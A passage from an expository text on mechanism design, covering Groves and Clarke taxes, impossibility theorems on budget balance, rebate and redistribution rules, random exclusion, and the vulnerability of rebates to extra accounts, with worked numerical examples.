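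The difference arises because the operator can build the inspection system over the objections of sellers 2 and 3 but can't take the good without the owner's agreement. If it could, the owner would receive nothing under the Clarke tax, the buyer would still pay 6, and the operator would have a surplus of 6. Likewise, the project causes a deficit if the operator has to protect everyone from loss. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a version of the tax in which each person pays the project's cost minus the others' total reported willingness to pay. Seller 1 would then pay 50 and sellers 2 and 3 would each receive 5, which raises only 40 for a project costing 60. The table shows both versions, with taxes on top of the equal cost shares.

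| | Net value | Clarke tax | Payoff | Tax if nobody may lose | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Seller 2 | −15 | 0 | −15 | −25 | 10 |
| Seller 3 | −15 | 0 | −15 | −25 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 30 | −20 | −20 | 30 |

### The Green–Laffont theorem

In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that no choice of $h_i$ solves this problem in general. If payoffs are quasi-linear and each participant may attach any values to the options, no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the efficient option and always balance its budget.

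The first of the argument's two steps is to show that, when decisions are efficient, only Groves taxes leave participants no reason to lie. If two reports lead to the same decision but different taxes, a participant will send the one with the lower tax, so the tax can depend only on the decision and the others' reports. If a participant's report changes the decision, its tax must rise by exactly the others' total loss or fall by exactly their total gain. Otherwise, a participant whose own values nearly tip the balance would do better to lie. This step assumes that participants may hold any values, so that values close to every tipping point are possible.

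It remains to show that Groves taxes can't always balance. Take two people, each of whom values a project at either 10 or −10. For the taxes to sum to zero, $h_1(v_2)+h_2(v_1)$ must equal the total value of the efficient decision. This is 20 if both want the project and 0 otherwise:

$$\begin{aligned} h_1(10)+h_2(10)&=20, & h_1(-10)+h_2(-10)&=0,\\ h_1(10)+h_2(-10)&=0, & h_1(-10)+h_2(10)&=0. \end{aligned}$$

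The equations in the top row add up to 20 and those in the bottom row to 0, but both rows contain the same four terms, so no functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ can satisfy them all. With three people, the same check covers eight combinations, and it fails if each person's value is either 40 or −15.

If nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo, even weak balance is impossible. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura 2026) lists this as a separate impossibility. It follows from the Groves formula. Let $S$ be the total gain from the efficient decision, so that $i$'s payoff is $S-h_i$. Whatever the others' values are, $i$ could have values for which $S=0$. Participant $i$'s payoff would then be $-h_i$, so $h_i$ must not be positive if $i$ is to avoid a loss. Since $h_i$ doesn't depend on $i$'s values, $i$'s payoff must always be at least $S$. The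 payoffs of all $n$ participants therefore total at least $nS$, but the decision produces a gain of only $S$, so the operator must add at least $(n-1)S$, which is 4 in the trade and 20 in the project.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Dominant strategies are a demanding requirement, so an operator might settle for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't remove the deficit from efficient trade if both sides are free to refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer, one seller and one object. Each trader's value is private and statistically independent of the other's. The possible values overlap, so neither trader knows in advance whether trade is worthwhile. Payoffs are quasi-linear, and each trader must expect to do no worse by taking part. Under these assumptions, no mechanism can realise every worthwhile trade without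 an outside subsidy.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value $b$ gets the good with probability $b/20$. Buyers with slightly higher or lower values could imitate this buyer, and one with a higher value would gain the extra value whenever they trade. To discourage imitation in both directions, the expected payoff must rise with $b$ at exactly the rate $b/20$. A buyer with a value of 0 must not expect to lose, so a buyer with value $b$ must expect at least $b^2/40$, which averages 3.33 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also expect at least 3.33 on average. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 3.33 in total, so the operator must add at least 3.33 per pair on average, which is exactly the subsidy the Clarke tax requires.

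Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. In a double auction, both sides name a price and trade halfway between the two prices if the buyer's is higher. For values between 0 and 20, this mechanism has an equilibrium in which the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 5. The buyer with a value of 10 would bid 8.33 and the seller with a value of 6 would ask 9, so they would not trade. The equilibrium still captures 84% of the possible gains. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that no unsubsidised mechanism does better in this setting, but that the double auction also has other equilibria, some of which produce no gains.

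The impossibility result depends on what values the traders might place on the good. If buyers always valued it above 12 and sellers below 8, a fixed price of 10 would produce every worthwhile trade and balance the budget. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result also depends on quasi-linear preferences. Efficient trade becomes possible if the traders are sufficiently risk-averse, or if gaining or losing money changes how much they value the good. Garratt and Pycia's mechanism sometimes uses a lottery to decide who gets the good, particularly when the two traders value it almost equally, which is the case that causes the impossibility in the original model.

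### Why Absolute Scoring and Fair Ranking are possible

In Absolute Scoring, honesty is a dominant strategy, the indices are correct and the taxes always sum to zero. The Green–Laffont theorem rules out this combination when participants may value the options in any way, but truth types all want accurate indices, so Absolute Scoring doesn't contradict the theorem. Naghizadeh and Liu remark that the outcome is best both for the group and for each individual, so it's no surprise that the mechanism achieves it.

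The equations above show why agreement helps. If everyone wants accurate indices, the best outcome always has zero error, so its total value is the same whatever the true qualities are, and constant terms $h_i$ are enough to balance the budget. The two-person project has a conflict because the total value rises from 0 to 20 only when both people want the project.

These mechanisms also fall outside the theorems for other reasons. Absolute Scoring uses the operator's own observations, while a Groves tax depends only on participants' reports. The standard theorems assume that people know what each option is worth to them, but a truth type doesn't know how much it values a particular set of indices, because that depends on the others' true qualities. Fair Ranking uses no money, so it balances automatically, but honesty there is only an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy.

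With image types, the accurate indices may not be the efficient ones. The theorems don't directly apply to an operator who wants accuracy even when it is inefficient. They do apply once the operator has to weigh participants' interests against each other, for example when it decides whether to build the inspection system.

### Paying for expected effects

A Groves tax depends on how a report actually affects the others. Kenneth Arrow, and independently Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed basing the tax on the expected effect instead. Let $E_i(\hat v_i)$ be the expected total value of the decision to everyone except $i$, given $i$'s report and assuming that the others are honest. The tax is

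$$t_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}E_j(\hat v_j) - E_i(\hat v_i).$$

Participant $i$ receives $E_i$, its expected effect on the others, and pays an equal share of what each of the others receives. Each $E_i$ is paid out once and collected once, so the taxes sum to zero for every set of reports. A participant's report affects its tax only through its own $E_i$. When the others are honest, its expected payoff therefore rises and falls with the expected total value, which is highest if it reports truthfully.

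In the trading example with values between 0 and 20, the formula gives a simple transfer. After a fixed adjustment to treat both sides equally, a buyer who reports $b$ pays a seller who reports $s$ the amount

$$5+\frac{b^2-s^2}{40},$$

whether or not they trade. The buyer at 10 pays the seller at 6 a price of 6.60. They trade, both gain, and the operator adds nothing. But honesty is no longer dominant. A buyer who discovered that the seller's value was 6 would report just over 6 and pay about 5. The operator must also know the distribution of values, and the traders must believe in the same distribution.

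Participation is the bigger difficulty. A buyer with a value of 4 who meets the same seller pays 4.50 and receives nothing. Buyers with values below about 8.2 and sellers with values above about 11.8 expect to lose by joining, and together they make up about 41% of each side. Changing the fixed adjustment only helps one side at the other's expense, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies. The mechanism therefore suits a group that can require its members to take part, or one that signs them up before they know their own values. (Goods that outsiders can enjoy without paying make voluntary participation harder still.)

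### Betting on related information

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that the two traders' values are independent. But reports on the same seller are related, so an operator can penalise lies with bets that cost honest participants nothing on average.

In the earlier two-type product example from peer prediction, a rater who had a good experience thinks another rater's experience was good with probability 0.71, while a rater who had a bad experience puts the probability at 0.54. If a rater reports a good experience, the operator gives the rater a bet with a stake of 10, which wins 2.90 if the other report is good and loses 7.10 if it is bad. An honest rater breaks even on average, but one who is lying about a bad experience expects to lose 1.70. The operator can construct a similar bet for raters who report a bad experience. A third participant takes the other side of each bet, so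 the budget balances.

Once the bets deter lying, the operator can choose the rest of the tax to balance the budget or compensate those who lose from the decision. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) places several earlier mechanisms in this line of work. One is from d'Aspremont and colleagues (2004), who identified a condition on participants' information under which an operator can balance the budget every time without changing its decisions.

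The bets may have to be very large. If a lie would gain a rater 5, the stake must be about 29, and an honest rater with a good experience then loses about 21 whenever the other rater had a bad one. If the two probabilities differed by only 0.01 instead of 0.17, the stake would have to be 500. Participants who dislike risk or can't pay such sums would stay away. The operator must also know accurately how the participants' information is related, as in peer prediction.

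### Giving the imbalance to an outsider

The simplest way to dispose of the surplus of 30 from the inspection project is to give it to an outsider with no say in the decision. No seller can then gain by changing the size of the surplus. If the outsider counts as part of the group, the budget balances exactly. The Green–Laffont theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when everyone in the group has private values.

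Bengt Holmström introduced an outside "budget breaker" of this kind in a theory of how managers can motivate teams. The team pays the outsider a large sum when it performs poorly, so no member wants to be responsible for a failure. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* describes an objection by Eswaran and Kotwal, who argued that the outsider has a strong reason to bribe someone to misbehave.

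Suppose three people must each pay 20 towards a project worth 25 to each of them. If anyone fails to pay, the operator cancels the project and gives the money it has collected to an outsider. Everyone prefers to pay, since this leaves them 5 better off. But the outsider can offer one person 10 to withhold payment, collect 40 from the other two, and keep 30. If the others expect the bribe, they won't pay either, and the project is cancelled with no money collected.

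The Clarke tax is even easier to corrupt. Seller 2 can raise seller 1's tax from 30 to 39 by exaggerating its own loss. This costs seller 2 nothing, so an outsider who receives the surplus could buy the false report with even a tiny payment. Covering a deficit with outside money is also risky. In the trade, if the buyer reports 100 and the seller reports 0, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives 100 from the operator, and the two can share it. Dominant strategies remove the incentive to lie alone, but they don't prevent agreements like these.

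### Leaving the payment rule uncertain

Odahara suggests another way to remove a surplus. The operator publishes several payment rules, each of which balances exactly, and commits to a procedure for choosing one after the reports are in. The procedure can't depend on the reports. Participants don't know how often it will select each rule, and they judge the mechanism by the worst payment they might face.

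For example, suppose three bidders in a Vickrey auction value an item at 9, 6 and 1. The highest bidder pays 6 and the operator has a surplus of 6. Odahara replaces this with two rules:

| Payment rule | Tax on bidder 1 | Tax on bidder 2 | Tax on bidder 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey auction | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rule A | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A is the worst case for bidder 1, and rule B is the worst case for the other two. In their worst case, each bidder pays the same as in the original auction. Odahara fixes these assignments in advance and applies the formulas to every set of bids, so a bidder who looks only at the worst case has the same incentive to be honest as before. The taxes always balance, and nobody pays more than in the original auction.

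This method works only if participants are uncertain about the probability of each rule. If they knew the probabilities, they would care about their average payments. Those averages would sum to zero because the payments under each rule do, so they could never match an original tax that left a surplus. Odahara proves that even a little uncertainty is enough to balance any tax scheme that never runs a deficit, but the payments grow as the uncertainty shrinks. For example, if the operator has three rules and guarantees to use each at least 27% of the time, bidder 1 may have to pay 14 for an item worth 9, and no other set of balanced rules could keep every payment below 10.

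The approach works for surpluses like the one from the inspection project, but in the main class of rules Odahara studies, it can't repair a deficit like the one from the trade. It also depends heavily on how people judge uncertainty. If bidder 2 raises its bid from 6 to 8, it still loses the auction, but its refund under rule A rises from 3 to 4. Its worst case is unchanged, so the theory treats the two bids as equally good. But a bidder who assigns rule A any positive probability would strictly prefer to lie. Participants in a system that runs every week could also learn how often each rule comes up, so the approach suits occasional decisions better than regular ratings.

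### Knowing the size of the gain

Nakamura asks how much an operator would have to know to avoid the impossibility results while keeping honesty a dominant strategy and protecting everyone from loss. The operator can avoid a deficit if it knows a number $r$ such that the total gain $S$, whenever positive, lies between $\frac{n-1}{n}r$ and $r$. It can then give each participant a payoff of $S-\frac{n-1}{n}r$ instead of the full $S$.

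Suppose the operator in the trade example knows that any gain is between 2 and 4, so $r=4$. It sets the Groves taxes as before but charges each trader an extra 2 if they trade. With the buyer's value at 10 and the seller's at 6, the buyer pays 8 and the seller receives 8, so the budget balances. If the buyer's value were 9, the buyer would still pay 8, the seller would receive 7, and the operator would keep 1, with both traders still gaining from the trade.

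Exact balance requires more information. Nakamura proves that in this framework, when there are three or more options, the operator must know the exact size of any positive gain. Avoiding a deficit also becomes harder as the group grows. With two participants, the lower limit can be half the upper one, but with 20 it must be at least 95% of it.

A wrong estimate doesn't affect honesty or cause anyone a loss, but it can affect the decision or the budget. If the operator uses $r=4$ and the buyer's value is 12, the gain is 6, each trader receives a payoff of 4, and the operator has to add 2. If the buyer's value is 7, the gain is only 1 and the mechanism blocks a worthwhile trade. An operator worried about deficits would choose a high $r$, at the risk of rejecting good projects. Nakamura's analysis takes the estimate as given and does not address how to motivate whoever supplies it.

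## Returning collected taxes without spoiling the incentives

An operator with a surplus usually wants to return it, but a badly chosen refund can undo the incentive to report truthfully that the tax created. In the inspection project, where the sellers' net values are 40, −15 and −15, splitting seller 1's Clarke tax of 30 equally among the sellers lets seller 2 gain 3 by reporting −24, because seller 2's report affects how much seller 1 pays.

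The standard remedy is to calculate each participant's rebate only from the other participants' reports. Participants can't influence their own rebates, so their best reports stay the same. In a Groves tax, the rebate becomes part of $h_i$, so designing a better refund means choosing a better $h_i$.

Absolute Scoring is more forgiving. Write $d_i$ for participant $i$'s charge, the squared gap between its report and the operator's observation. Naghizadeh and Liu share each charge among the other $K-1$ participants. If the operator instead divided all the charges equally among all $K$, the tax would be

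$$d_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_j d_j=\frac{K-1}{K}\left(d_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d_j\right).$$

This is the original tax multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. With three sellers, a lie of 0.2 costs 0.027 on average instead of 0.04, and the operator can restore the original incentive by multiplying every charge by 1.5. Splitting the money equally is harmless here because a seller can enlarge the pool only by raising its own charge, and it gets back a third of the increase. In the inspection project, however, seller 2 enlarges the pool at seller 1's expense.

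### The smallest revenue the others' reports allow

In 2006 Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a rebate that works with any Clarke tax. As Guo (2026) explains in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, each of the $n$ participants receives $1/n$ of the lowest total revenue that any report from that participant could have produced, given the others' reports. A participant's actual report therefore doesn't affect their own rebate. The rebates can't cause a deficit, because each is at most $1/n$ of the revenue actually collected.

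Suppose four people bid 10, 8, 5 and 3 in a Vickrey auction, which raises 8.

| Bidder | Bid | Others' bids | Smallest possible revenue | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8, 5, 3 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 10, 5, 3 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 10, 8, 3 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 10, 8, 5 | 8 | 2.00 |

If bidder 1 had bid nothing, bidder 2 would have won and paid 5, so bidder 1's rebate is a quarter of 5, or 1.25. Bidder 2's rebate is also 1.25. Bidders 3 and 4 could not have reduced the revenue below 8, so each receives a quarter of 8, or 2. The rebates total 6.50 and the operator keeps 1.50. In general, the operator keeps $2/n$ times the gap between the second- and third-highest bids, which is at most 20% of the revenue with ten bidders and 2% with a hundred.

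The rule stops bidders from raising their own rebates, but they can still raise one another's. If bidder 3 bids 7 instead of 5, it still loses the auction, but the rebates of bidders 1 and 2 each rise from 1.25 to 1.75, so those two could pay bidder 3 to bid higher.

Hervé Moulin, and separately Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer, found rebates with a better guarantee for auctions of identical items in which each bidder wants one. Gujar and Narahari (2008), in *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*, give the general formula. With four bidders and one item, it reduces to

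$$\frac{2}{7}y_2-\frac{1}{7}y_3,$$

where $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the second- and third-highest of the others' bids. In the example, the four rebates are 1.00, 1.00, 1.86 and 1.57, which add up to 5.43. That is less than Cavallo's rule returns for these bids. But the formula never returns less than 57% of the revenue, while Cavallo's rule can return as little as 50%. With one item and $n$ bidders, the guaranteed share is

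$$1-\frac{n-1}{2^{n-1}-1},$$

or 98% with ten bidders, compared with 80% under Cavallo's rule. No other rebate that depends only on the others' bids and never causes a deficit or a loss can guarantee more.

These rebates are linear, meaning each is a sum of the other bidders' bids with fixed weights. Gujar and Narahari prove that linear rebates can't guarantee any positive share when the items differ and a bidder's value for one item is unrelated to its value for another. To avoid a deficit, the formula must give no weight to the highest bids, which leaves nothing to return for some sets of bids. A nonlinear rebate can still guarantee a positive share, and so can a linear one when a single number determines all of a bidder's values, as with advertising slots that differ only in how many clicks they attract.

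Researchers have begun to automate the search for such rules. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had language models write mechanisms as short computer programs and improve them over many rounds. A separate step repaired any program that broke a requirement, such as the requirement to avoid a deficit. The system rediscovered a known redistribution rule with a theoretical guarantee, in a form people can read and check.

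### Why public projects are harder

In the inspection project, Cavallo's rule returns none of the 30, because the smallest possible revenue is zero for all three sellers. If seller 1 had reported a net value of 0, the project would have been rejected with or without seller 1, and nobody would have owed anything. If seller 2 or seller 3 had reported 20, the project would have gone ahead even without seller 1, so nobody would have owed anything.

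The operator can return nothing in a public project where each participant might value the project at nothing or at its full cost. Whatever the others report, a participant could have agreed with their majority so strongly that no single person changed the decision, and then no one would owe tax. The operator can return something only if it can rule out such reports. For example, if it knew that sellers 2 and 3 could not benefit from the project, their smallest possible revenues would be 15 instead of 0, and each would receive 5.

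Published reputations are also public goods, so an operator that uses a Clarke tax to decide what to publish or how to audit should expect the same difficulties as in a public project, rather than those of an auction.

Researchers judge refunds for public projects by the share of the best possible total value that participants keep in the worst case. If a project isn't built, the money participants keep counts as value. In the inspection project, building is worth 70 to the sellers (60 + 5 + 5) and not building leaves them with the 60 it would have cost, so the best possible total is 70. The Clarke tax takes 30, which leaves them with 40, or 57% of that total.

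In 2012 Victor Naroditskiy and colleagues proved upper limits on the share that any efficient, deficit-free mechanism can guarantee when honesty must be a dominant strategy. For three people, the limit is two-thirds, and they found a mechanism that reaches it. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained small neural networks to find others. For three people, one of them is simple enough to write down. With the project's cost scaled to 1, and $x \leq y$ denoting the other two people's values,

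$$h(x,y)=\tfrac23\max(x+y-1,\,0)+\tfrac16\max(5x+3y-2,\,0)+\tfrac23.$$

In the inspection project, seller 1 still pays 30, but sellers 2 and 3 now receive 7.50 each and the operator keeps 15. The group ends up with 55 of the possible 70, or 79%.

In easier cases, this guarantee leaves sellers with less than they would keep under the Clarke tax. If the system is worth 60 to each of the three sellers, everyone agrees and the Clarke tax collects nothing, but this formula charges each seller 20. Together they keep 120 of a possible 180, exactly the guaranteed two-thirds. The formula can also leave individuals worse off than if they had stayed out, because this line of research doesn't require mechanisms to prevent that.

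For four people, the limit is also two-thirds. Successive hand-designed and computer-assisted rules guaranteed 33%, 46%, 60% and 62.5% before Guo's network came within 0.01 percentage points of the limit. It did the same for five people, where the limit is 71.4%. Larger groups remain further from their limits:

| Participants | Best earlier guarantee | Guo's 2023 guarantee | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
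| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 58.3% | 71.5% | 86.8% |
| 7 | 57.1% | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 69.0% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 54.7% | 83.7% |

For more than five people, nobody knows whether any mechanism reaches the limit.

Guo calculated these guarantees exactly by using an optimisation program to find the worst possible reports. Random testing can make a rule look much safer than it is. One rule for ten people guarantees 68.5%, but its worst result in 10,000 random trials was 76.5%. In *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, Wang, Zuo and Guo (2021) trained a network on random reports to serve as a rule for ten people. On further random reports, it preserved at least 89.6% of the value without a deficit. When a second network generated deliberately difficult reports, the rule paid out so much that the operator lost up to about six times the value of the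 best decision.

As groups grow very large, the guaranteed share levels off at 10.2% under a 2016 rule and at 50% under a 2019 rule. Under another 2019 rule it approaches 100%, but only if everyone's value is a fraction with a limited denominator. Without that restriction, the rule can fail completely. If each of $n$ people values the project at exactly $1/n$ of its cost, the operator keeps nearly three times the project's total value.

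Guo's 2026 paper removes the restriction. The ideal $h_i$ depends on the total of all the reports, which includes participant $i$'s own. The new mechanism fills the gap with a report drawn from the other participants, averages over the possible draws, and estimates how far the total falls short of the project's cost. The error in this estimate follows a known formula that also depends on the total, so the mechanism can estimate the error in the same way and correct for it. It then corrects the remaining error, and so on for $m$ rounds. A small surcharge prevents any deficit. The share of value lost is at most

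$$2\left(\frac{1}{H_m}+\frac{4m2^m}{n}\right), \qquad H_m=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m.$$

More rounds reduce the first term, and larger groups allow more rounds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo reworked into readable form.

The result settles a question that had been open since 2012, but it has little practical use so far. The sum $H_m$ grows so slowly that the formula guarantees nothing for groups of fewer than about 10,000 people. It exceeds the 50% of the older rule only for groups of more than 100 trillion. (The mechanism may perform better than its proven bound.)

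### Passing charges around a ring

An operator can also decide in advance who receives each charge. The balanced version of peer prediction does this by making one rater pay another's score. The same idea works for a group decision if the operator arranges the participants in a ring so that each one's charges cancel against those of its neighbours.

In *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) adapted an older mechanism to correct underinvestment in computer security. When one network invests in protection, the networks connected to it also become safer. Each network ignores this benefit to the others when it decides how much to spend, so together they spend too little. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) call the mechanism the Externality mechanism in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*.

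Each of the $N$ users proposes how much every user should invest and a price for each investment. Write $\chi_{i,k}$ for user $i$'s proposal for user $k$'s investment, and $\pi_{i,k}$ for the price that $i$ proposes for it. The operator sets each investment $\hat x_k$ to the average of the proposals and collects the tax

$$t_i=\sum_k\Big[(\pi_{i+1,k}-\pi_{i+2,k})\,\hat x_k+\pi_{i,k}(\chi_{i,k}-\chi_{i+1,k})^2-\pi_{i+1,k}(\chi_{i+1,k}-\chi_{i+2,k})^2\Big].$$

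The users are numbered in a ring, so the first user follows the last. User $i$'s tax has three terms. The first charges $i$ for the investments at a price that the next two users determine, so $i$ can influence the quantities but not its own price. The second penalizes $i$ for disagreeing with the next user's proposals. The third returns to $i$ the penalty that the next user owes.

With three users and a single investment, the taxes sum to zero because their terms cancel. The three prices per unit are $\pi_2-\pi_3$, $\pi_3-\pi_1$ and $\pi_1-\pi_2$. Each $\pi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the prices sum to zero, and they all multiply the same $\hat x$. If $P_i$ is user $i$'s penalty, the penalties and refunds are $P_1-P_2$, $P_2-P_3$ and $P_3-P_1$, which cancel in the same way. For example, the users might propose investments of 5, 3 and 4, which average 4,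 and prices of 1, 3 and 2.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price term | 4 | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| Own penalty | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Refund of the next user's penalty | −3 | −2 | −4 | −9 |
| Tax | 5 | 5 | −10 | 0 |

User 1's refund does not depend on user 1's own messages, as the rule about rebates requires. User 1 receives user 2's penalty, which depends only on messages from users 2 and 3. With only two users, the refund would break the rule because user 1's own proposal would help determine it.

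At equilibrium the penalties disappear and only the price term remains. Economists call the resulting prices Lindahl prices. Each user faces its own price, chosen so that everyone wants the same investments. A user who benefits greatly from another's security pays towards it, and a user whose investment protects many others receives money. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that every Nash equilibrium produces the investments with the lowest total cost. They don't specify how users would find an equilibrium, but they expect it to involve repeated rounds of messages. The budget balances at every step along the way, so the operator doesn't need a reserve while the users are still adjusting. (Whether users would join in the first place is a separate problem.)

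### When the total depends on the recipient's own message

Sometimes the total to be returned can't be split into shares that don't depend on their recipients' own messages. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013) encountered this problem in *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition*, with a mechanism for sharing network capacity. Users state how much capacity they want, and the operator multiplies every demand by a common factor $r$ so that the total fits within the capacity.

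Suppose three users share a link with a capacity of 10 and demand 4, 8 and 8. The total is 20, so $r=0.5$ and they receive 2, 4 and 4. At a price of 3 per unit, they pay 6, 12 and 12, or 30 in all. The operator could try to return this money by giving each user

$$\frac{r}{2}\times 3\times(\text{the other two users' demands}).$$

These rebates are 12, 9 and 9, which add up to exactly 30. But $r$ depends on everyone's demand. If user 1 demanded nothing, $r$ would rise to 0.625 and user 1's rebate from 12 to 15. Users would therefore demand too little.

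Sinha and Anastasopoulos solve this by having each user also report a prediction $\rho_i$ of $r$ and pay a small penalty proportional to $(\rho_i-r)^2$. The operator then calculates each user's rebate using the average of the other users' predictions in place of $r$. User 1 can no longer affect its rebate, and the penalty gives every user a reason to predict $r$ correctly. At equilibrium all the predictions equal $r$, so the penalties are zero and the budget balances.

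The operator may lose money away from equilibrium. If user 1 raised its demand to 12 while everyone still reported 0.5, the operator would collect 30 for the link's capacity but pay 42 in rebates (12, 15 and 15). Only large penalties would cover the whole gap. The Externality mechanism avoids this risk because its charges cancel for every set of messages.

### Excluding someone, destroying the money or accepting a worse decision

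The simplest safe way to dispose of a surplus is to destroy it. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, but in the four-bidder auction the group keeps only 2 of the 10 that the item is worth to the winner. Giving the money to an outsider costs the bidders just as much, but somebody still benefits. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) separates the two cases for this reason. The ordinary Clarke tax already gives the best result if a seller or other outside party receives the surplus and that party's gain counts. Finding the best mechanism is much harder if the money is burned and so counts as a loss. As the previous section showed, an outside recipient may also have a reason to corrupt the reports.

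Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont suggested giving the money to someone inside the group who has no say in the decision. The operator picks one participant at random, ignores that person's report, applies the tax to everyone else and gives the excluded person the proceeds. The budget always balances, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. The price is that the operator sometimes excludes the wrong person. In the four-bidder auction, the results are:

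| Excluded bidder | Winner's value | Price, paid to the excluded bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bid 10) | 8 | 5 |
| 2 (bid 8) | 10 | 5 |
| 3 (bid 5) | 10 | 8 |
| 4 (bid 3) | 10 | 8 |

The group keeps 9.50 on average, compared with 8.50 under Cavallo's rule. The operator should draw the name only after all the bids are in. Otherwise, the excluded person could pay a losing bidder to push up the price.

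The method does even better in the inspection project. If the operator excludes seller 1, the other two reject the system. If it excludes seller 2 or seller 3, the project goes ahead, and seller 1 pays 15 to the excluded seller. The sellers' combined gain averages 6.67, whereas they lose 20 in total with the Clarke tax and 5 with Guo's three-person formula. In the worst case for three people, random exclusion preserves seven-ninths of the best possible total on average, more than the two-thirds limit for efficient rules. But an individual seller can still lose, as when the operator excludes seller 2 and seller 3 loses 15 from the project and receives nothing.

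Mishra and Sharma (2018), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, ask how far this idea can go in an auction for one item. They consider rules that give the item to the highest bidder with probability $\pi_1$, to the second-highest with probability $\pi_2$, and so on, with higher bidders never having a lower chance. If honesty is to be a dominant strategy, equal bidders are to get equal treatment and the budget is to balance at every set of bids, the probabilities must satisfy

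$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^k\binom{n-1}{k-1}\pi_k=0.$$

For four bidders, this is $-\pi_1+3\pi_2-3\pi_3+\pi_4=0$. Always choosing the highest bidder makes the left side −1, so that rule cannot balance the budget exactly. Random exclusion gives the top two bidders probabilities of winning of 3/4 and 1/4, which satisfy the equation. A lottery with equal chances also satisfies it but wastes far more.

Random exclusion is the best rule of this kind for up to eight bidders. For nine or more, Mishra and Sharma find a better rule that sometimes gives the item to bidders ranked below second. Under their rule, the highest bidder wins with a probability of 92.3% when there are nine bidders (88.9% under random exclusion) and 99.4% when there are 14. Nobody ends up worse off by taking part, whatever the lottery's outcome.

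The table compares the methods' guarantees for a single item, measured as the share of the highest bidder's value that the group keeps in the worst case. For balanced ranking, this share is an average over the lottery.

| Bidders | Cavallo's rule | Best efficient rebate | Balanced ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0% | 57.1% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 9 | 77.8% | 96.9% | 92.3% |
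| 14 | 85.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

With four or five bidders, occasionally picking the wrong winner is better than losing money. With six or more, the best efficient rebate wastes slightly less, but balanced ranking leaves no money to dispose of.

A lottery may be unacceptable when the stakes are high or when participants can't verify that the draw was fair. Conitzer asks whether a computer can quickly find the best exactly balanced mechanism without randomisation, even for two participants with short lists of possible values. If lotteries are allowed, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

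### Extra accounts that collect rebates

Most of these methods have the weakness that someone who can open several accounts may collect several rebates, because the rebate depends on taking part, though not on what the recipient reports.

Suppose nine image types, each with a quality of 0.5 or lower, use Absolute Scoring with $c=1$ and $g_i(x)=x$. Each overstates its quality by 0.5 and owes an average charge of $0.25+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the operator's observations. Because they all owe the same average charge, each one's rebate offsets its charge on average, and its expected tax is zero. If somebody opens an extra account and reports its quality honestly, that account owes only $\sigma^2$ on average but receives an average rebate of $0.25+\sigma^2$, so it gains 0.25 on average.

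With three honest extra accounts, there are 12 accounts in all. Each extra account shares in the charges of 11 others, of which only nine are exaggerating, so it nets

$$\frac{9\times0.25}{11}\approx0.205,$$

and the three together net about 0.61. With $m$ such accounts, the total is $2.25m/(m+8)$. This approaches 2.25 as $m$ grows, which is everything the nine exaggerators owe for their exaggeration.

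If one of the nine owns the three extra accounts, its original account now pays 0.07 on average, leaving the owner with a gain of about 0.55. The extra accounts also weaken the tax on the original account, because they return three-elevenths of any charge on it to the owner. The original account's best overstatement therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.69, if its quality is low enough to leave room for an overstatement that large. The operator's books still balance exactly, so they don't reveal the problem.

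If everyone reports honestly and the operator observes all accounts equally well, an extra account earns nothing on average. Clarke tax refunds don't have this safeguard. Under Cavallo's rule, bidder 4 in the auction could open another account and bid 0. With five participants, bidder 4 would receive 1.60 twice instead of 2.00 once. Under random exclusion, the extra account would raise bidder 4's chance of receiving the 8 from one in four to two in five, so bidder 4's average income would also rise from 2.00 to 3.20.

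One remedy is to divide the charges in proportion to something that is hard to fake, such as the number of sales the operator has verified. Absolute Scoring keeps both its incentive for honesty and its budget balance as long as a participant's reports don't affect its share and each charge goes entirely to the other participants. An account with no verified sales then collects nothing, but a genuine new seller also collects almost nothing and still owes its own charge.

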